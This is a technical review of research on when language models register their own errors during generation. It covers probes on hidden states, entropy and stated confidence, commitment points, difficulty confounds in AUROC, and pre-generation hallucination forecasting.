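# When during generation a language model registers that it has made an error

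## What it means to make, commit to and register an error

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. These models get sums wrong and misstate facts. When they run as agents with access to a computer, they also delete the wrong file or email the wrong person. Researchers have found traces of such mistakes inside these networks, in some experiments before the mistake appears in the text and in others only afterwards. The timing matters because a program that catches a bad command before it runs can discard it instead of having to repair the damage later.

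Published studies disagree about when a language model registers that it has made an error. Loose use of the words "error", "commit" and "know" explains part of the disagreement, but the rest is real.

### One token at a time

To write one token, the model runs once over the text so far, in what is called a forward pass. At every layer and token position, the network computes a vector of numbers called the hidden state. It then uses the hidden state at the last position to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest of the procedure. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the scores, which are converted to probabilities, and a sampler uses these to draw one token at random. (Greedy decoding instead always picks the most probable token.) The program appends the token to the text, and the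 next forward pass reads it.

The sampler is outside the network and draws a token only after the network has computed the probabilities, so the hidden states in that computation cannot contain the result of the draw.

Take the sum 27 + 48, which is 75, and a model that writes one digit per token. It has read "27 + 48 =" and is about to write the first digit. The probabilities here are invented:

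| Case | Probability of 7 (right) | Probability of 6 (wrong) | Probability of 5 (wrong) | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped carry | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 6 |
| Unlucky draw | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 6 |

The output shows the same 6 in both cases. With the dropped carry, the network added 2 and 4 and lost the carried 1. This error is in the computation and exists before any digit appears, so hidden states at the equals sign can already reflect it. With the unlucky draw, the network computed the sum correctly, but the sampler picked the 6, which had an 8 percent probability. Hidden states in that forward pass can reflect the 10 percent chance of a wrong digit, but none can register the error itself until the next pass, when the network processes the 6.

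Experiments support both parts of this. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit sums to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and read its hidden states at the equals sign. Simple classifiers recovered the first digit the model was about to write about 92 percent of the time. From the same states, they recovered the first digit of the true answer more than 90 percent of the time, including on sums the model then got wrong. Classifiers trained to predict whether the coming digit would be wrong mostly exceeded 90 percent accuracy, on a set where half the answers were wrong. The input numbers were almost perfectly readable at layer 5, but the true answer became readable only much deeper in the network, which suggests that the network did at least some of the addition, rather than the classifiers doing all of it.

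The closest evidence on the draw comes from *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026). They held a context fixed, appended one token chosen by its rank in the model's own probabilities, and examined the next forward pass of Llama-3.1-70B. The higher the token's surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), the more widely the model spread its next probabilities. Hidden states tracked the surprise, and pushing them towards "high surprise" widened the spread, so the network uses this quantity. In the invented example, the 6 has a surprise of 2.5 after the unlucky draw but only 0.1 after the dropped carry, so the pass that reads it has almost nothing to react to after the dropped carry. An unusual but correct word is also surprising, so surprise alone does not show that a token is wrong.

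Sampling does sometimes pick a bad token. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes extreme cases, including a random Tibetan token in the middle of coherent reasoning, but these episodes were brief and the model recovered. More ordinary tokens can do more damage. In one word problem from Troshin and colleagues, greedy decoding continues "the cleats cost" with 20 and reaches the right answer, while a sampled 30 leads to a wrong total. They trained a classifier on hidden states to flag positions where sampling is dangerous, so it detects the risk of an error beforehand rather than an error that has already happened. The error analysis in *LEMMA* (2025) also links errors to sampling. Nonsensical errors in mathematical reasoning become more common as temperature rises and are generally absent under greedy decoding, where nothing is drawn at random and any error comes from the model's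 computation.

### Probes and other instruments

Most claims about hidden states rest on a probe, a small classifier that someone trains to read one property from them. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, follow the usual recipe. They put questions with known answers to a model, let it answer, and mark each answer right or wrong. They save the hidden state from one layer at one token position, and fit a classifier that predicts the mark from that vector. Held-out questions decide which layer to use, and further questions test the result. In its simplest form the probe computes

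p(error | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself does not change during any of this. A good probe shows that the information was there for an outside reader. It does not show that the rest of the network makes any use of it.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong output a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC can mislead because it measures only ranking. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave top confidence to nearly every answer, right or wrong, so their confidence would not make a useful error alarm. Their AUROC was still between 0.53 and 0.68, above chance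 only because of the 3 to 13 percent of answers that received lower confidence.

Two other instruments need no access to hidden states. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens: H = −Σ p log p, summed over the tokens. In the invented sum, both cases have an entropy of 0.38 (using natural logarithms) because they contain the same three probabilities in a different order. Entropy therefore cannot distinguish a correct computation from a confidently wrong one. It also varies for reasons unrelated to correctness. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* that, in all five models they tested, certainty was higher for digits, symbols and punctuation than for ordinary words, and higher for the later pieces of a split word than for its first piece.

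Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) had models append two percentages to every reasoning step, one for the step and one for whether the whole solution was still on track. The models generate these percentages as text, by the same process as the rest of the answer, and the percentages hardly fall when a step goes wrong.

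### Wrong by what standard

Calling an output wrong means judging it against a standard, and researchers do not agree on one. Orgad and colleagues cite a survey that counted 31 different frameworks for "hallucination", and they use the word for any error. The four standards that matter most here are the facts, the model's own knowledge, the user's intention, and harm.

A model that has learned something false can give an answer that matches what it learned but is factually wrong. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. On some questions the model was usually right, so its occasional errors contradicted both the facts and what it evidently knew. On others it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, and for some of these the right answer never appeared. An error of that last kind contradicts only the facts, and the network may contain nothing that conflicts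 with it. The probe results fit this reading, since the probes identified questions with many scattered answers at an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but questions with one consistent wrong answer at only 0.59 to 0.67.

Failing to do what the user intended and causing harm are two further, separate kinds of error. If a user asks an agent to clear out old backups and it deletes the newest one, it has not done what the user wanted, even though every command is valid and its account of what it did is accurate. If a user asks it to publish a list of customers' home addresses and it does, it has done what the user wanted but harmed the customers. Training a probe on trivia questions does not teach it to detect either kind of error.

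A model can also register a departure from its own plan that is not an error by any of these standards. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food, put the words "Haggis is" into its reply, and then asked whether someone had written the opening for it. Llama flagged the insertion, although "Haggis is" is neither false nor harmful. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted an unlikely word in a model's reply, and the model said the word was an accident. When they also injected the concept behind the word into the model's earlier hidden states, the model said it had intended the word. The check compares the text with an earlier internal state, so a false statement that the model sincerely believes would always pass.

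### Decodable, acted on, stated

The phrase "the model knows it is wrong" can refer to three different observations. Researchers may be able to decode the error from the model's hidden states. The model may change its later output in response to the error, for instance by redoing a step. Or the model may state the error in words.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a case where errors can be decoded from a model's hidden states but the model still goes on to the wrong answer. They had Qwen2.5-3B solve competition mathematics problems with written reasoning. A probe on the hidden state at the end of the reasoning separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95, and a probe on the first step alone reached 0.79. The model's stated confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 on wrong solutions and 4.87 on right ones. The researchers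 then tried four ways of using the signal to improve accuracy, including steering the hidden states away from the "error" direction, and none gave a meaningful gain.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model can keep writing hedges and rechecks long after its answer has settled, while the probability of that answer barely changes. The doubt a model expresses may therefore have no effect on its answer.

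Evidence from inserted text suggests that a model's silent reaction to an insertion and its explicit report of one depend on different internal signals. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that surprise drives the silent reaction, a wider spread of probabilities. But the information that flips the model's stated verdict on whether someone had prefilled its reply lay entirely outside the directions that encode surprise and entropy. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that detecting an insertion, resisting it and disavowing it need separate measurements.

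### Commitment

A model can write a wrong token and still reach the correct answer. If the answer is 75, for example, it might start with a 6 and then correct itself, writing "65, no, 75". Error onset is the first token or step at which the output is wrong. Commitment is the point after which the model's own continuations rarely reach a correct result. Commitment can come well after error onset, or before it if a bad plan rules out the right answer before any false statement appears.

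To locate commitment, researchers cut the text at some point and sample several continuations, called rollouts, to see how many still end correctly. Scalena and colleagues use a quicker variant. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, force an immediate answer, and find the sentence that most increases the probability of the model's final answer. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest, so the change is usually abrupt. The largest jump came around the middle of the reasoning on average, but models differed widely. It came after 13 to 23 percent of the tokens in one of Google's Gemma 4 models, and after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b. Scalena and colleagues track the final answer whether it is right or wrong, and they include only solutions where the reasoning made a large difference to its probability. *How Post-Training Influences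 Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between being able to give the correct answer at some point and still giving it at every later checkpoint, since a model can reach the right answer and then lose it.

A commitment point in text always depends on the chosen token limit and threshold. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026), one small model limited to 1,024 tokens per rollout seemed to reach turning points midway through its reasoning, after which it could suddenly solve the problem. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of its reasoning. The apparent turning point marked where the remaining work began to fit within the limit. Small samples also add noise. If the true success rate is one half, three or more of four rollouts will still succeed 31 percent of the time. But some states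 really are in between, and 55 of the 148 borderline cases that Bulut extended to eight rollouts stayed borderline.

Commitment is much simpler to define for an agent's action. A tool call is structured text that a surrounding program executes, and commitment happens when the program runs it. A model can follow a false sentence with a correction, and the reader sees both, but it cannot unsend an email. Until the program runs the call, something can still stop it.

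### Before, at or after

By convention, the hidden state "at" a token is the one computed in the forward pass that reads that token. The model therefore computes the state at the equals sign before the digit is sampled, and the state at the 6 afterwards.

If a model registers an error before making it, its states at earlier positions should distinguish outputs that are about to go wrong from those that are not, as Sun and colleagues found for arithmetic. If it registers the error as it makes it, the signal should appear or jump at the wrong token. Consistent with this, Orgad and colleagues find that probes work best on the tokens that carry the answer. An error caused by an unlucky sampling draw can't be registered any earlier than the wrong token. If the model registers the error only afterwards, the signal should be absent at the wrong token and appear later, for example once the text has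 contradicted it.

Behaviour gives looser evidence. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) let a model write 100 tokens of a solution, had a second model corrupt them (turning 1.5 into 15, for example), and measured how often the original model still reached the right answer. Recovery suggests that the model acted on the error at some later point, but it doesn't show when the model registered the error, since hidden states may have represented it from the first altered digit onwards. A planted error is also more like the unlucky draw than the dropped carry, because the network never computed it. Success at catching planted errors may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model catches its own miscalculations.

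All three answers can be true at once, for different errors.

### A probe may be reading the question

Hard questions produce more wrong answers, so a probe that has learned to recognise hard questions will score well at detecting errors even if it measures nothing about the output itself. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and one answer to the hard question is right. Every answer to the easy question gets a score of one, and every answer to the hard question gets a score of zero. Across all twenty answers, this score has an AUROC of 0.9 for picking out right ones. Within either question the AUROC is 0.5, because all ten answers have the same score.

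Bulut puts this as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example 18 of the 100 pairs do, so λ is 0.18. Many studies collect one answer per question, which makes λ zero, and then the published figure contains no same-question comparisons at all.

The effect is large enough to account for much of the literature. Bulut predicted which of 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were correct, using only how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This scored 0.873, within the 0.79 to 0.95 range reported for published probes. Bulut then rebuilt one of those probes, which uses the first four tokens of a solution. It scored 0.849 when pooled over problems, but 0.496, about chance, when comparing right and wrong attempts at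 the same problem. A probe trained to ignore differences between problems scored no higher than 0.556 anywhere in the first 512 tokens. These results cover one 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and leave open what happens later in a solution. Still, they are reason to distrust any early signal that hasn't been tested on right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

Comparing right and wrong outputs for the same question controls for difficulty, and some signals still distinguish them. Yuan and colleagues made this comparison on whole solutions. Wrong ones scored clearly higher in three of four models and barely higher in the fourth, with only 13 to 24 usable problems per model. They did not make the comparison on the first step, so the 0.79 quoted above may mostly reflect difficulty. Zhou and colleagues found that token-level certainty carries information about difficulty early in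 the output, while its weaker information about correctness is concentrated near the end. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) used a looser control, matching questions by how many other models solved them, and stated confidence still had an AUROC of 0.74.

Comparing answers to the same question does not remove every shortcut available to a probe. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 74 percent of same-question pairs, but a word-counting classifier that read only the text did so in 75 percent. A step's position is another shortcut. Theron labelled every step from the first mistake onwards as off track, and the step number alone predicted that label with an AUROC of about 0.7, better than the model's stated confidence did.

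All answers sampled for a question share the same prompt, so their hidden states are identical until their first tokens differ. In the same-question control, a probe that uses only the prompt's hidden states must therefore score exactly 0.5 within each question. Such a probe can detect information about the question and the model's odds of answering it correctly, but not about the particular answer about to be sampled.

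## Signals before the answer begins

Before a language model starts writing its answer, it has already computed hidden states for every token of the question. Researchers can use these states to predict better than chance whether the answer will be wrong. In an early example, *FactCheckmate* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier on the hidden states to predict whether the answer would contain a hallucination. The classifier was right more than 70 percent of the time. When it predicted a hallucination, a second component adjusted the hidden states to steer the model towards a more factual answer.

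### How well the question predicts the error

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a stronger version, which they first called HALT. It feeds the hidden states of the question's tokens from one middle layer into a small neural network, which estimates the chance of a correct answer. They tested it with three small chat models on trivia (TriviaQA), questions drawn from Google searches (NQ-Open and WebQuestions), and multiple-choice questions in 14 professional and academic subjects (MMLU-Pro). GPT-4o marked the answers. Each cell below gives the AUROC from the question alone, then from the question and answer together.

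| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.83 |

The question-only probe averages 0.81, and reading the answer as well raises the average only to 0.85. The question-only probe also beat semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, in 11 of the 12 settings. It needs far less computation than semantic entropy, less than 0.1 percent of what generating a single token takes, and it can run while the model starts to answer.

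Bhatnagar and colleagues collected one answer per question, so λ in Bulut's formula is zero and every comparison behind these scores is between different questions. A probe could do well on MMLU-Pro, for example, partly by recognising which subjects the model is bad at. The researchers also report the best-performing layer for each setting, which may inflate the scores slightly. However, the signal transfers between benchmarks. When they fixed the layer, trained a probe on one benchmark and tested it on another, most question-only scores for Qwen still fell between 0.72 and 0.88.

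Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, ran a similar comparison on five models with at most 9 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). A simple probe of the FactCheckmate type, which averages the last layer's hidden states over the question, scored between 0.56 and 0.70. Their own probe, which learns which parts of the question to weight most heavily, scored between 0.59 and 0.86. Question length alone never scored above 0.60, so the probe isn't just flagging long questions. When the models were asked to state their confidence before answering, those statements scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so they barely reflected the risk that could be decoded from the hidden states.

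How much a probe gains from access to the answer depends on the task. On Natural Questions, the collection of Google queries that NQ-Open is drawn from, the best probe with access to the answer beat the best question-only probe by an average of only 0.005. With Qwen3.5-9B, the question-only probe did better, at 0.82 against 0.77. On HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts, access to the answer added 0.07 on average and 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B. Miftakhova and Zaytsev conclude that as answers get longer and need more reasoning, more of the uncertainty arises during generation, where a question-only probe can't detect it.

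Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found almost no sign of a coming error before the answer began. They trained linear probes on the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, and the probes' accuracy at predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong was close to random. Probes trained the same way could often predict other behavior many tokens ahead, such as whether the model would refuse to answer or break a required format. The probes made predictions only when confident. On a set of malicious and harmless requests, they made a prediction in 83 percent of cases and were right about refusal more than 90 percent of the time.

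The contrast makes some sense, because whether a model will refuse is a fact about the model, while whether its answer is right also depends on the world. But this difference doesn't explain why other probes succeed on multiple-choice questions. Ashok and May used a simple linear probe on a single token, and their models wrote an explanation before answering. Either choice could have hidden a weak signal.

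### Model size and training

In *Detection Without Correction* (2026, first titled *Before the First Token*), Roy, Misra and colleagues examined how the signal changes with model size. They gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. For each model, they trained one probe on the hidden state just before the first answer token, and others on the states at the next four positions.

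| Model | Parameters | AUROC before the first token | AUROC four tokens later | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.864 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.596 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.680 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.054 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.989 |
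| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.038 |

Roy and colleagues interpret this as a change with scale, in which models below 400 million parameters have no reliable signal and several larger ones have their strongest signal before the answer starts. The table supports this only weakly. GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, scores higher before the first token than Pythia-6.9B, which is about 60 times its size. The evidence for an early peak is also weak. Roy and colleagues write that the result for Pythia-1.4B remains significant after a Holm–Bonferroni correction for seven tests, but that correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, and the smallest here is 0.012.

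They also compared the probes with a much simpler measure, the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. This average beat the best probe by 0.02 to 0.10 in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. So the probe's advantage is that it is available earlier, because the average can't be computed until the model has written its answer.

Unlike FactCheckmate, they failed to correct errors using the signal. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden state before the first token fixed none of the wrong answers in any model, though they tried this at only one position. The zero rate is also odd because they report it even under random sampling, where chance alone should have fixed a few answers.

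Of the two largest models in the table, Pythia-6.9B is a base model, trained only to predict text, while Qwen2.5-7B was also trained to follow instructions. They also differ in design and training data, so we can't tell from this pair which difference explains the gap in their scores. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison, between base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. On multiple-choice questions, a probe on the state before the first token scored 0.61 to 0.87 for the instruction-tuned versions, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for the base versions of Llama. When the probe could also read one generated token, its score rose by an average of 0.030 for base models and 0.005 for instruction-tuned ones. Instruction tuning seems to move the signal earlier, perhaps because instruction-tuned models answer immediately, while base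 models often begin with filler.

### When the right answer was available

Yeom and colleagues also looked for the right answer in the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. An answer can start in several ways, so they added up the probability of every token that begins an accepted wording:

P(right concept) = Σ P(v | question), summed over all such first tokens v

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. Among the tokens that could begin it, "Saint" had a probability of 0.24, "C" had 0.13 and "St" had 0.12, and the total for the right answer was about 0.50. But the most probable single token was "Mos", at 0.31, so greedy decoding chose it and the model wrote the wrong answer, even though it had put more probability on the right one.

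Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if the right answer's first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2 at the step where the answer began. They call this step "commitment", which is different from the point of no return defined earlier. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. Commitment failures made up 16 percent of errors in the smallest models, 41 percent in Qwen2.5-72B and 47 percent in Llama-3.1-70B.

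Those percentages overstate how often the right answer was available. In about 80 percent of commitment failures, the first token fit the right answer and the model went wrong afterwards. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability on "Adam" may have had nothing to do with Adam Smith. Cases where the first token fits no accepted wording, as with "Mos", are clearer, and they make up between 3 and 10 percent of all errors.

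Splitting probability over several wordings explains the cathedral example, but it mainly affects small models and base models. In the clear cases from Qwen2.5-72B Instruct, almost all of the right answer's probability was typically on a single token, and the wrong token was typically 1.65 times as probable as all the right wordings together. Yeom and colleagues also tried grouping variant tokens before choosing the most probable group, but this fixed only 1.8 percent of the clear cases in that model and 6.7 percent in its base version. In the large instruction-tuned models, then, the right answer in a clear case usually has substantial probability, but the wrong answer has more.

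This total can't be used to warn of an error, because computing it requires knowing the right answer. It also depends on the model starting its answer immediately. When Yeom and colleagues asked for full sentences, the model assigned the right answer almost no probability until just before naming it.

### Why the signal is a forecast

When a model samples its tokens at random, a probe that reads only the prompt can't detect the error in a particular run. Two runs from the same prompt have identical hidden states until the sampler draws the first token, so the probe gives both the same score even if one fails and the other succeeds. Its AUROC within a single prompt is therefore exactly 0.5.

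A better probe, another layer or a larger model makes no difference, because the information that separates the two runs does not exist yet. What does exist is the probability that a run will fail. Miftakhova and Zaytsev define it as

p*(x) = Σ P(a | x) · 1[a is wrong]

where x is the prompt, the sum runs over all possible answers a, and the last term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

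Suppose a prompt fails in 40 percent of runs, and 100 runs give 40 wrong answers and 60 right ones. An ideal probe outputs 0.4 every time, so it gives both answers the same score in all 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A system that stops runs scoring above 0.5 would miss all 40 errors. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would stop all 40, but also the 60 runs that would have been right. No threshold can separate the two groups, even though 0.4 is the correct probability of failure.

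Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 completions of each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two right and two wrong completions. Asked to complete "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", it wrote the right answer, Naypyidaw, 3 times and a wrong one, such as Yangon, 17 times. The right and wrong runs of each prompt were identical before the first generated token, and they clearly separated at that token in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. The hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted how often the model got each prompt wrong (a correlation of 0.776), though not significantly within any one category of prompt.

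The same reasoning applies to training these probes. The usual method labels each prompt by whether the greedy answer was wrong. For the prompt that fails 40 percent of the time, that label is either 0 or 1, so it differs from the true risk by 0.4 or 0.6. Miftakhova and Zaytsev instead sampled ten answers per prompt and trained the probe on the fraction that were wrong. This raised AUROC in 13 of 15 model-dataset combinations and left it unchanged in the other two. Ten samples still give a rough label, with a standard error of about 0.15 when the true rate is 0.4.

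AUROC is also hard to interpret as a score for forecasts, because the best possible value depends on the mix of prompts. If a model fails 10 percent of the time on half the prompts and 90 percent of the time on the other half, a perfect forecast scores 0.90. If the failure rates are 40 and 60 percent, it scores only 0.60. A probe may therefore have a high published AUROC because its prompts were easy to tell apart, or a low one even though its forecasts are close to the best possible.

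The argument doesn't apply in the same way to greedy decoding, where every run from a given prompt gives the same output. There p* is either 0 or 1, and a probe could in principle predict every outcome. The dropped carry in the earlier sum is an error of this kind. Random sampling is similar when a prompt nearly always fails. Akarlar's model invented details about a fictitious "Zilbermann constant" in all 20 completions, and for such a prompt, a good forecast is nearly as useful as detection. But even under greedy decoding, a correct prediction doesn't show that the probe has detected the error, because it may only be responding to the question's difficulty.

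### Where a forecast is enough

A system can make many useful decisions before it answers, knowing only the risk of error. It can pass a risky question to a stronger model, search for documents first, or decline to answer. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to run a search, and the search would prevent the error, then searching is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 10 percent. The prompt that fails 40 percent of the time is well above that threshold, so searching is worthwhile whether or not the system can predict which runs would fail.

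Bhatnagar and colleagues designed their probe to estimate the risk of error while the model starts answering, so that the system can hand high-risk questions to a slower, more reliable method. On TriviaQA, they report that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 85.7 percent to 91.6 percent when it skipped the riskiest fifth of questions, and to 97.7 percent when it answered only the safest two-fifths. The 85.7 percent figure is doubtful because their table of labels gives 56.7 percent for the same model and benchmark. The probe may still rank questions well by risk, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

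A forecast is much less useful for catching rare errors on prompts that the model usually answers correctly. If a prompt fails in 2 percent of runs and a company runs it 10,000 times a day, it produces about 200 errors a day. Those errors get the same low score as the 9,800 successes, and sending every run to a stronger model would eliminate the savings from using a cheaper one. A forecast also doesn't help in choosing among several answers to the same question. If the model writes five answers to the prompt that fails 40 percent of the time, about three will be right, but the probe doesn't indicate which ones.

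Predicting errors before the answer begins also works poorly when the errors don't come from missing knowledge. Bhatnagar and colleagues say their method can't detect false beliefs that the model learned from its training data, or logical mistakes made during reasoning. The first limit fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that probes do poorly on questions to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer. The second is partly due to timing, because a mistake in the tenth step may depend on tokens that the model sampled in the first nine. Probes that read partway into an answer have more information. On MMLU-Pro, the DRIFT probe's AUROC was 0.05 higher when it read the whole answer than when it read only the first 5 percent.

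For an agent, the first prompt leaves out even more. An agent asked to tidy a folder hasn't yet seen the file names, one of which may be misleading. The hidden states at the prompt might reflect that tidying folders is risky in general, but they can't reflect a mistake about a file the agent hasn't read yet. A check for that mistake has to come later, for example just before the tool call that deletes the file.

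## Signals at the wrong token

A factual error often lies in specific words. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is New Haven, a port city", the error is "New Haven", because the capital is Hartford. Researchers can therefore compare the model's hidden states and probabilities at the wrong words with those before and after them.

### Where the signal peaks

Orgad and colleagues call such words the exact answer tokens, meaning that altering them would change whether the answer is correct. They had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generate free-form answers to questions using greedy decoding, and used a language model to pick out the exact answer tokens. They then trained probes at every layer, at token positions from the end of the question to the end of the answer.

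The signal was strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model started its sentence, and peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again near the end of the answer but stayed below the peak. Each cell below gives the AUROC for Mistral-7B Instruct, then for Llama 3 8B Instruct. WinoBias tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to.

| Position of the probe | TriviaQA | WinoBias | Mathematics |
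|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
| Last token written | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.82 |

The middle row covers the last exact answer token. Probes there did better than probes on the first exact answer token or the token before it, and probes one token later did about as well. So the error is easiest to decode once the model has processed its complete wrong answer, slightly after choosing it.

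Each question has only one greedy answer here, so question difficulty probably inflates every row. Difficulty can't easily explain the rise from the first row to the second, since both use the same questions. However, an obscure name in the answer might make a hard question easier to recognise. Orgad and colleagues also report that their probes can tell right from wrong answers to the same question. But on tasks that need a different skill from the one they were trained on, the probes did no better than simple measures based on output probabilities.

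In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) investigated where the information at the answer tokens comes from. They trained probes on 12 models and then blocked attention to the key words of the question. Attention is the mechanism that lets later positions use information from earlier ones. The probe's prediction flipped for some answers, which they call question-anchored because the prediction relied on information from the question. It stayed the same for others, which they call answer-anchored.

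In one test, replacing the subject of the question with one from another question changed the probe's prediction far more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. In another, deleting the question and running the model on its answer alone shifted the probe's output for question-anchored answers but barely changed it for answer-anchored ones. Answer-anchored cases tended to involve obscure facts, and the models got them wrong more often.

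The split between answers whose verdict flips and answers whose verdict doesn't is probably real. Luo and colleagues measured how strongly each verdict depended on attention to the question, and the measurements formed two separate peaks. Sorting by flips alone couldn't show this, because it always produces two groups, even if reliance on the question varies smoothly. The split also helps explain why AUROC rises at the answer, since evidence in the answer can't exist until the model has written it.

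### The first wrong token

A wrong answer usually takes several tokens, and some are easier to detect than others. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators had marked every stretch that the documents contradict or don't support. The median stretch is six to eight tokens long, depending on the model. Snel and Oh recomputed the output probabilities of four models, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, and tested how well simple measures separate hallucinated tokens from the rest.

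Entropy did best, with an AUROC close to 0.8 on the first token of a hallucinated stretch in all four models. On later tokens, no measure did much better than 0.5.

The drop makes sense if most of the uncertainty is about which thing to name. Before writing "New Haven", a model may spread probability across several cities. Once it has written "New", few continuations are plausible, and "Haven" may get a probability close to 1 even though New Haven is the wrong city.

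Part of the 0.8 may be unrelated to errors, however. Snel and Oh compared the first hallucinated tokens with all non-hallucinated tokens, many of which are predictable words or word endings. The first token of a correct name also tends to have high entropy, so a fairer test would compare the first tokens of wrong and correct names. The results also varied a lot between responses.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the fairer comparison because it compares right and wrong short answers at the same position. In Llama-3.1 8B on TriviaQA, entropy was highest at the first answer token and then fell sharply. First-token entropy separated right from wrong answers nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse. Across 16 models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, first-token entropy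 had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.83.

First-token entropy is calculated from the model's probabilities before the token is sampled, so it is the same whether the sampled token turns out right or wrong. When a model answers immediately, the entropy is therefore another forecast from the prompt. In a longer text, it also reflects everything the model has written so far.

Sok and colleagues also tested whether the first token affects the outcome. They placed the first token of the right answer in the model's reply and let the model continue. For answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Using a random first token instead lowered accuracy.

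A correct first token is also a hint, because someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without having known the answer. To control for this, the researchers gave four models a right and a wrong first token for the same question, matched for the type of answer and the probability the model had assigned them. The models' continuations had lower entropy after the right token in 60 to 67 percent of questions, compared with 50 percent by chance. So the models' probabilities contain some information about the right answer beyond the hint, but not much.

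### Names and dates in long answers

The studies above locate the wrong token after the fact. A monitor has to find it while the model is writing, with no labels showing which words are names or where an error might start. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked models for long, detailed answers and had Claude Sonnet 4 check the names, dates, citations and similar details by searching the web. They then trained a linear probe to score each token as the model produced it. A stronger version also trains small add-on weights inside the language model (a method called LoRA), which can alter what the model writes.

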